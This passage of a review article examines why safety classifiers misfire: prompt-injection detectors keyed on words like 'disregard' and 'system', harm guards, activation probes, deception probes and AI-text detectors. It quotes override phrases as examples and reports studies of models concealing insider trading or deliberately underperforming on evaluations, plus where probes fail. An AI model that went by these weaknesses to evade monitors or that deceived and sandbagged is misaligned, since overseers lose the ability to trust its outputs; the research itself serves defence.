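| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

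DeBERTa had the highest F1 and flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts in the ordinary test, but it flagged nearly a third of the public prompts about security. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 7% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks, even at the 1.2% false-positive rate.

ProtectAI's detector flagged 41.0% of the specially written prompts, close to its 43.4% on NotInject as a whole, but only 8.3% of the public ones. Testing this detector on prompts written to contain cues therefore greatly overstates its false-positive rate on public prompts about similar subjects. The linear classifier showed the opposite pattern, so there is no simple way to convert a rate from one kind of test to the other.

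Shire and Kim also tested a hand-written list of keywords and text patterns. It caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts. The list was not trained on data, so its false positives come directly from the vocabulary that harmless security prompts share with attacks.

### No threshold was good enough

Shire and Kim varied the threshold from 0 to 1 for each of the three detectors they had trained, looking for a setting with an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. No setting met both conditions in any training run. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the linear classifier. The lowest rate in any single run was 12.3%, with DistilBERT.

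In one run, DeBERTa gave 62.8% of the 1,472 harmless security prompts an attack probability of 0.1 or less, and 32.1% a probability of 0.9 or more. About 5% fell between these values, so moving the threshold within that range would change few decisions. Recalibrating the probabilities would not help either, because standard methods leave the prompts ranked in the same order.

Shire and Kim chose the two limits, and a developer could accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false positives. At a threshold of 0.5, ProtectAI's detector met the limit on false positives but missed 14.2% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

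### What the linear detector learned

The linear classifier gives each word or pair of words a weight, so Shire and Kim could see directly which ones it used as cues. It multiplies each weight by a value that reflects how prominent the word or pair is in the prompt. A word with a weight of 5 and a value of 0.2 adds 1 to the logit, which would raise an attack probability of 50% to 73%.

| Word | Weight |
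|---|---|
| tool | 5.88 |
| internal | 5.83 |
| disregard | 5.18 |
| system | 5.11 |
| guidelines | 5.03 |
| directives | 4.86 |
| instructions | 4.53 |
| context | 4.53 |
| concealed | 4.49 |
| hidden | 4.06 |

These were the strongest words related to security or instructions, but common words such as "and", "the" and "you" had larger weights. Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the harmless public prompts, and terms for systems, tools or context appeared in 39.2%.

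Shire and Kim quote two harmless requests that the classifier flagged, both from users who wanted to prevent attacks. One user asked why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool, and the classifier gave the request an attack probability of 0.717. The other asked for help writing a system prompt that resists attempts to hijack the tool's role, and that request received 0.850. The classifier adds up its evidence without accounting for how the words fit together, so it can't distinguish a question about an instruction from the instruction itself.

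The weights may also explain some of the false positives in specialist fields. The linear classifier flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, compared with 1.2% or less in medicine, finance and code. Legal documents often mention guidelines, directives and instructions, though Shire and Kim did not test whether these words caused the errors.

Shire and Kim could not inspect DistilBERT or DeBERTa in the same way. Both may rely on similar words, but the results suggest that they also use other cues. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts with an explicitly instruction-like structure, such as a request to act as a character or run a script, and 24.7% of the rest. Format also mattered. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of harmless security prompts when Shire and Kim wrapped them in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, and 91.8% when they added a prefix resembling a system prompt, although the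 prefix might make some prompts less clearly harmless.

Surface cues can cause misses as well as false positives. DistilBERT caught 43.5% of attacks phrased for computer code, while the linear classifier caught 91.6% after training on the same data, so the data alone can't explain DistilBERT's result. Shire and Kim did not establish whether surface cues explain it.

### Hard negatives that help only with similar prompts

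The obvious fix is to train the detector on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that contain the cues. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts that they had written to the training data, retrained DistilBERT and DeBERTa five times each, and repeated the tests. The table compares their results with Li and Liu's fix for InjecGuard. In both cases, the "similar" test set resembles the added training examples, and the "different" one comes from another source.

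| Detector | Similar test set, before | Similar test set, after | Different test set, before | Different test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| InjecGuard | 35.7% | 12.7% | 12.1% | 8.9% |

The hard negatives almost eliminated false positives on the specially written prompts but made no real difference to DeBERTa's results on the public ones. DistilBERT improved by 7.1 points on the public prompts, but its results varied too much between training runs to establish that the hard negatives caused the improvement. F1 on the ordinary test hardly changed for either detector.

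The written prompts probably share habits of phrasing that public prompts lack. If a detector learns to treat this style as a sign of harmless text, it has little training error left from which to learn the difference between mentioning an instruction and giving one. This would explain why new prompts in the same style pass while public prompts don't, but Shire and Kim have not tested the explanation directly. They found that using 419 hard negatives instead of 100 did not consistently improve results on public prompts, so the size of the set doesn't seem to be the problem.

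The harmless examples in the original training data may also have contributed. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased all the harmless examples taken from public collections, whereas many of the public test prompts were in users' own words. DeBERTa might therefore treat unpolished writing as a sign of an attack. It flagged 37.0% of the public test prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations that supplied no harmless training examples. It flagged 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly, which had both supplied harmless training examples that were then paraphrased. The collections also differ in content, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of writing style.

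Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, trained detectors for assistants that answer questions about stocks, films and Python code. The training data included harmless requests that GPT-4o wrote using NotInject's trigger words. The detectors wrongly flagged at most 2.1% of new requests generated in the same way, but 21.0% of the requests in NotInject. Training on harmless uses of the trigger words was not enough to prevent false positives when the surrounding sentences changed.

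Hard negatives might still work. Shire and Kim did not try training on hard negatives from public collections, which would be the natural next experiment. It should also leave out one collection at a time for testing, which matters for activation probes too.

### Keywords in broader safeguards

Similar cues affect classifiers that screen for harmful requests of any kind. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words associated with each label in these classifiers' training data. They scored each pair of word w and label y by its local mutual information:

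$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm is large if the word makes the label much more likely, and the first factor gives more weight to words that occur often. Like the z-score for artefacts, the product can pick out common words that are only moderately linked to a label.

In the training data of the classifier WildGuard, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmful prompts more often began with commands such as "Write", "Create" or "Generate". So a grammatical habit of the people or programs that wrote the examples became a cue. One harmless prompt labeled "harmful" began by asking for a social media campaign that discusses obesity.

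Tasawong and colleagues tested whether words associated with harm influence the classifiers by joining random selections from the 100 words with the strongest association. The strings had no meaning, so the correct label was "safe". Both WildGuard and NemoGuard generally flagged more strings as the number of these words increased, while random words from the vocabulary did not have this effect. The experiment shows that the words influence the classifiers, but it does not show how often they cause false positives in use, because word lists are unlike real requests.

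On six benchmarks, WildGuard's recall averaged 93.6% and its precision 69.2%. Precision was 98.4% on XSTest, where words associated with harm and with safety appeared in harmless prompts in proportions close to those in the training data. It was only 39.9% on OR-Bench, where harmless prompts contained about twice as many harm-associated words as safety-associated ones. But precision was 92.6% on WildGuard's own test set, where harmless prompts also contained more harm-associated words. The mix of these words therefore can't explain all the differences between benchmarks. Precision also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, which differs between benchmarks.

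The researchers then tried to subtract the cue's contribution without retraining WildGuard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which removes most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and adjusted the original score f(X) as follows:

$$f_{\text{adjusted}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\lambda\,f(X_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Here λ depends on the share of associated words in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the original logit is 3, the shuffled prompt's logit is 2 and αλ is 0.3, the adjusted logit is 2.4.

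Applying the full-strength correction for words associated with harm raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, more than doubling the share of harmful prompts it missed. Many of these words are real evidence of harm, just as "amazing" is real evidence that a film review is positive, although context can override both. The correction reduced the words' influence even where they had helped WildGuard classify prompts correctly.

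## Linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations

Developers who run their own language model can screen its inputs without a separate detector by using an activation probe, a linear classifier trained on the numbers the model computes as it processes each text. The probe needs little extra computation because the model computes those numbers anyway. It may still learn keyword shortcuts, even though the numbers capture much of what the text means.

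### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. To get one vector per text, researchers usually choose a layer and take the last token's vector, which can include information from all the tokens before it. Some average the vectors of several tokens instead.

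The simplest probe is logistic regression with one weight for each number in the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, training adjusts these 4,096 weights and one constant, and leaves the language model unchanged.

A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb but explains how to bake bread must represent the difference between the two requests somewhere, which is the main reason to expect a probe to detect meaning. But the activations also encode the text's language, format and phrasing, and a probe can use any of these that correlates with the label in the training data. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiments, probes usually relied most on whichever feature shifted the average activations furthest.

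### Harmless content in a harmful frame

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful requests came from public datasets such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. On held-out requests from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every language model they tried. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. Wording alone is therefore almost enough to separate the harmful and harmless requests in these datasets, so high accuracy on them is not evidence that a probe detects meaning.

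The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence frame. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, GPT-4o reworded these new sentences, changing the frame but keeping the harmless content. The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

| Language model | Harmful collection | Original test | Harmless content, same frame | Harmless content, reworded |
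|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100% |

Across all the collections tested, the probes' accuracy on the swapped sentences was between 8% and 37%. Every swapped sentence was meant to be harmless, so the false-positive rates were 63% to 92%.

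The recovery after rewording suggests that the frame had caused these errors, but odd wording could also explain them. GPT-4o was told to choose similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some swapped sentences were probably odd, and rewording may have removed the oddness along with the frame. The comparison also lacks harmful requests reworded in the same way, so a probe that labelled all reworded text harmless would have scored just as well.

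The probes seem to have relied on alarming words as well as the frame. The content swap had removed words like "bomb" and kept the frame. XSTest, a collection of prompts for testing whether safety systems overreact, includes safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues found false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on these questions.

Changing the layer or classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network all scored 99.0% on the original test and between 23% and 30% on swapped sentences.

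### The same probes miss harmful requests

A probe that relies on the phrasing of one harmful collection should also miss harmful requests phrased in other ways. Wang and colleagues tested this by training probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then applying them to collections they had not seen. These are the results for the largest model from each family:

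| Language model | Harmful collection in training | Dolly, harmless requests flagged | HarmBench, harmful requests caught | AdvBench, harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
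| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Recall did not exceed 43% for any of the seven models. In several rows, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless requests than of harmful ones, so a flagged request was less likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

Both the false positives and the misses are consistent with each probe flagging the wording that went with the positive label in its own training data, whether or not the text is harmful, as the refund rule did. One possible cue is whether the text is a command. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca has many instructions, so a probe trained on the two could treat commands as a sign of harmless text and miss the many AdvBench requests that are commands. In WildGuard's training data, by contrast, commands were more common among harmful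 prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test this cue.

The language models themselves did much better than the probes. When asked directly whether a request was safe, three of them classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly and almost all of Alpaca and Dolly, so they could recognise most of the harm that the probes missed. This test used only the original requests, so it doesn't show how the models would handle the swapped sentences or XSTest.

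### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A probe trained on many datasets might depend less on the phrasing of any one, but it could still use the dataset as a cue when all of that dataset's prompts have the same label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts in total, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), prompt injections and harmless text. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was enough to label any prompt from these eleven.

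Fomin tested logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplies both training and test prompts, the AUC was 0.996 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained the classifier on all datasets except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. It also fell for three other models, from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

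The AUC of 0.912 was calculated by pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes (Fomin had merged two similar datasets). Scores from different probes may not be on the same scale, which could by itself lower the pooled AUC. But accuracy also fell, by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points, on the six datasets with an official test split when the dataset was missing from training.

Results varied widely from one missing dataset to another:

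| Dataset left out | Contents | Flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | harmless instructions and questions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | harmless instructions | 2.0% |
| Enron | ordinary company email | 17.4% |
| InjecAgent | attacks in the output of software tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 90.8% |
| LLMail | attacks in emails | 71.4% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 42.8% |

The false positives on Enron may come from the layout of the emails. When Enron is left out of training, the main sources of email are LLMail, which contains only attacks, and BIPIA, which is 95% attacks. A classifier could therefore learn to treat email layout as a sign of an attack, although Fomin did not test whether this caused the false positives.

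Testing a classifier on a dataset left out of training can still be too easy if a similar dataset stays in. Combined recall on AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when the whole category of harmful requests was left out.

At the default threshold, the probes flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts and caught 71.2% of jailbreaks. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, only about 1% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. The probes still compared well with some text-only detectors. At a higher threshold, they flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts and caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard flagged 3.0% and caught 28.9%. But Llama Guard caught more of the plainly harmful requests, 97.4% compared with 64.7% for the probes.

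### Which weights depend on a single dataset

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% using the same activations as the main probe, and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, with the aim of giving each feature a single, recognisable meaning.

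To find features whose usefulness depends on one dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight with and without that dataset in training. If w_j is the weight of feature j with all the data and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing, the coefficient retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.80 in the full probe. If its weight stays between 0.75 and 0.85 whichever dataset is left out, its retention is 0.94. If its weight falls to 0.02 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.025. A negative retention means the feature switched from evidence of attack to evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

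Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) met this definition. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 features were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so comparing frequencies alone would have made them look like good evidence.

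A feature can have low retention without being a surface cue. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a genuine feature of that attack will also lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Removing the 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests.

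Seven standard repairs also failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training against a second classifier that predicts the dataset. Their effects on the leave-one-dataset-out results ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst repair removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, which suggests that some directions that identify a dataset also carry information about attacks.

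### A lie detector trained on instructions

Researchers also use probes to check a language model's own answers for deception. Here a false positive is an honest answer that the probe flags. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential deception probe in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe it and use it as their baseline in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Its training examples come in pairs that share a factual statement, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the", but the model is instructed to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a deceptive person in the other. The probe learns to tell the two apart from the activations on the statement, excluding its last five tokens. It had an AUC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation.

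Since both copies contain the same statement, its wording can't serve as a cue. But the label depends entirely on the instructions, so the probe may learn to recognise an instruction to deceive, regardless of what the model then says.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found evidence of shortcut learning in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar told the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely and trained probes to tell the two conditions apart, which they did with an AUC of at least 0.998. However, in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. A probe that matched the labels perfectly would therefore have a precision of only 59% to 71% as a detector of false answers. The probes separated these correct answers from honest examples as well as they separated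 the false ones. Kumar notes that the probes might be detecting an intention to deceive, but that recognizing the instructions would give the same result.

Honest text can also trigger a deception probe when no one has told the model to lie. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of the 2025 probes on honest texts with surface features of deception, such as sarcasm or reciting someone else's words. False-positive rates were often high. Like NotInject, this test can't measure recall.

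Natarajan and colleagues found that their baseline probe flagged many harmless passages of fiction. They also told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson, protect the company's reputation and play down certain information. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. They suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On a set of known facts that models had a motive to misstate, the probe's AUC was 0.374, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

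### Truth, role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from several properties that usually go with it. They had three language models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could pass this test by recognising the character's instructions. The researchers therefore also put the truthful answer and the false one after the same instructions, so that only the answers differed.

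Another test separated correctness from instruction-following. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give its answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data for the probe | Character's instructions for false answers only | Same instructions for both answers | Truth against obedience |
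|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (2025 baseline) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

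The fourth row shows that removing one cue can leave another in place. The probe's training pairs share a prompt, so it couldn't use the prompt as a cue, and it stayed accurate when both answers followed the same instructions. But when only the wrong answer followed the instructions, the probe nearly always ranked it as more truthful than the right one.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on statements similar to those behind the fifth row, plus questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. They labelled each answer by whether it was true, so these questions were counterexamples to the link between truth and obedience. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to break that link. The second column is stronger evidence because the characters and questions were new. The new probe's AUC was at least 0.900 on all three language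 models in both tests with the characters.

A probe that passes the tests for known cues may still rely on others. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUC was 0.171 when both answers followed a character's instructions. An AUC doesn't give the false-positive rate at any one threshold.

The studies disagree about which answers a deception probe should flag. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's false claims as lies even when it is role-playing a flat-earther, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason. Natarajan and colleagues want probes that ignore harmless role-play. The same flagged answer can therefore be a true positive in one study and a false positive in another.

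### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should train a probe for the specific kind of deception that worries them. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and outright lying, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The baseline had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

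The last figure is too favourable, because the researchers used the test results to pick the probes. A probe picked on half of a dataset came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The researchers also generated a dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets but was among the three best probes on only eight. Matching the probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, but many of the 16 probes responded to much the same thing, and a developer has to know in advance which kind to expect.

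A probe can do badly on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on invented, exaggerated and incomplete statements, then tested them on other lies. In one test, the model answered multiple-choice questions in a harmful setting and sometimes gave an answer it knew to be wrong. A logistic regression probe caught 96% of these lies, with an AUC of 0.64. The AUC must be at least t(1 − f), where t is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, so this probe must have flagged at least about a third of the honest answers. In another test, models falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. The same probe caught 1% of those lies, with an AUC of 0.14, possibly because it scores false denials like ordinary, honest refusals.

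A probe trained on one half of that second test had an AUC of 0.94 on the other half, so the activations did contain the information. Training on all three kinds of lie together did not give the best result on any test. Moustafa and colleagues suggest training specialised probes and another component to choose between them.

### Probes that carry over to new data

Variety in the training data helped in Kumar's experiments with writing style. Probes trained on plain answers did much worse when the model answered in the style of a pirate, a poet or a child, and those for the largest model did no better than chance. Kumar then added answers in four styles to the training data and tested the probes on four other styles. The average AUC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Each added style occurred with both honest and deceptive instructions,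 so style no longer predicted the label, but the instructions still did. These probes may therefore detect an instruction to deceive, in any style, rather than lies.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for parts of the activations that carry over from one kind of deception to another. Probes trained on role-play reached AUCs of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then described the activations by 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most. For each test, they used labelled test examples to select a small set of these components, 14 or 15 on average. Probes limited to these sets, but still trained only on role-play, reached AUCs of 0.929 and 0.832.

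Probes limited to the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the original. This suggests that the original probe relied mainly on features specific to the role-play data.

A developer can't run that search without labelled examples of the new kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the texts at the two extremes of each component, describe the contrast and rate how well it would apply elsewhere. The 19 components with the highest ratings gave an AUC of 0.881 for insider trading, which closed 78% of the gap to the search result, and 0.662 for underperformance, which closed 25%. These results come from one language model and one training set.

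## Detectors of AI-written text that accuse human writers

Schools, publishers and employers use classifiers to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A false positive is an accusation against a human writer. These detectors can use the predictability of the wording as a cue. Predictability is a matter of degree, and it is partly real evidence of AI authorship because language models write by choosing likely words.

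### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how unlikely the actual tokens were. For a text whose n tokens had the probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose that after "Thank you for", a model gives the words "your patience and understanding" the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity of these four words is 2.8, as if the model had chosen among about three equally likely words each time. If the last word is instead "biscuits", with a probability of 0.01, perplexity rises to 6.3.

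Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because a model built it from words with high probabilities, and other models trained on similar text tend to give those words high probabilities too. But some people also write predictably. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, in Czech texts. AI-written texts averaged 2.14, and human ones, mostly from newspapers and magazines, averaged 3.30. If entropy is normally distributed, a detector that flags texts below the midpoint of these averages would wrongly flag about 2% of these human texts. Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, averaged 2.34, and the same detector would flag about 85% of them.

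### Essays by non-native writers

In the best-known study of false accusations, published in 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the test essays and 5% of the eighth-graders' essays. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, adds that all seven flagged the same 18 test essays, which had lower perplexity than the others.

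The two groups were small and differed in age and assignment as well as first language. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) found the evidence of bias against non-native writers insufficient at the time, but considered it plausible because these writers may follow standard syntax more closely.

Al Ali and colleagues later ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the test essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with entropy, so low perplexity doesn't explain these false positives. In Czech, essays by non-native speakers had higher entropy than those by native speakers, probably because grammatical errors are hard to predict. None of the three detectors tested in Czech was consistently biased against non-native writers.

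*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the author and content the same. It compares 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers before and after human editing at a company where one of the researchers works. For some of the 13 detectors, the table shows how many of the documents from 2018 to 2022 each one flagged.

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
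|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The extreme rates partly reflect the method, because the researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied the same threshold of 0.5. The study also included no AI-written texts, so Binoculars' low rate doesn't show that it can detect them. The changes after editing are more informative. The same edits made some detectors more likely to flag a document and others less likely. The size of MAGE's drop is uncertain, because one table in the paper gives 9.1 points and another gives 13.0.

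### Formal essays and the typicality argument

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that detectors falsely accuse mainly people who write formal, fluent prose, including native speakers. Smirnov trained detectors mainly on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions, and tested them on texts that included formal essays by native-speaking students and *New York Times* articles. A detector built on ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, gave the median student essay a 99.5% probability of being AI-written.

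A public detector, chatgpt-detector-roberta, flagged 56% of the formal essays at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. Smirnov also set thresholds that flagged 5% of informal human texts. At those thresholds, the four strongest of eight detectors flagged 71% to 98% of the essays, while the other four flagged 2% to 12%.

Smirnov's explanation is that fine-tuning amplifies a scale the language model already contains. Before a model is trained as a detector, the direction in its activations from average human text to average AI text already orders texts roughly by predictability, which Smirnov calls typicality. A probe on these activations had an AUC of 0.752 on text from AI models absent from its training data, compared with 0.831 for the fine-tuned detector. The original activations therefore accounted for 76% of the detector's performance above chance (0.5).

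Smirnov then split the fine-tuned detector into a part that follows the old scale and a remainder. On text from new AI models, the first part had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.86 and the remainder only 0.55 to 0.60. Changing how typical the text was also changed the scores. When Smirnov made a model choose unlikely words more often, 86 of 100 texts that the detector had caught passed as human. Correcting the grammar of non-native writers' essays raised the estimated probability that AI wrote them by 0.15 to 0.21.

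If this account is right, the scale that lets a detector recognise text from new AI models also makes it flag formal writing by humans. Smirnov tried to separate these effects by adding a penalty on typicality during training. In one experiment, the AUC on text from other AI models fell from 0.94 to 0.36, and false positives did not decrease.

### Does training add nothing new?

The experiments support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Smirnov acknowledges that fine-tuning improved detection. A probe with only 25 labelled examples per class scored 0.893, higher than the fine-tuned detector, but according to the appendix, such examples come from the target data. Probes without them did worse than fine-tuned detectors.

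Fine-tuned detectors also learned cues other than typicality. When Smirnov compared AI and human texts with matching typicality, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on new AI models but stayed at 0.99 on *New York Times* articles, a source in the training data. The old scale failed to separate those articles from the output of 2025 commercial AI models, with an AUC of 0.5 or lower.

Classifiers that don't measure perplexity, or how predictable a text is, can also produce false positives on formal prose. One that Smirnov trained on short sequences of characters flagged 90% of the *New York Times* articles at its own threshold. A word-counting classifier built by Al Ali and colleagues flagged 80.2% of the thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT.

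The editing study is also hard to reconcile with the idea that all detectors share a single scale. Editing made the documents slightly more predictable on average, as measured by the detectors that compute predictability directly, yet it lowered the scores from MAGE and RADAR. Smirnov could reply that typicality inside a detector differs from perplexity measured with another model, but this makes the theory harder to test from outside.

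### Unfamiliar human writing

Detectors may also flag human writing because it is unlike the human examples in their training data. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of four text collections and tested each resulting detector on all four. The detector trained on peer reviews caught 99.9% of AI-written reviews at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the mixed collection used to train MAGE, it caught 3.4% of AI texts at the same false-positive rate.

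Another detector had an AUC of 0.920 on a new collection but caught only 4.2% of the AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate. This can happen when a small share of human texts get some of the highest scores, because the threshold must be higher than most AI texts' scores to exclude them. When Shen and colleagues left one subject area at a time out of training, the detectors did give many human texts from that area near-certain AI probabilities. Adapting the detector with a few labelled examples from the new area helped only partly. The published score distributions combine formal and informal areas, so we can't tell from them whether typicality or unfamiliarity caused the errors.

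Two studies used SHAP, as Hartmann and colleagues did, to look for the words or features behind the false positives. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) found that a RoBERTa detector trained on varied texts flagged 1 of 1,199 human news articles but 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions (17%). In one wrongly flagged introduction, the words that pushed the score towards AI included "John", "original" and "an". The researchers suggest that low perplexity caused the errors, but they did not measure perplexity. The same architecture trained on an extended version of HC3 flagged 43% of the news articles, so training data mattered at least as much as formality here.

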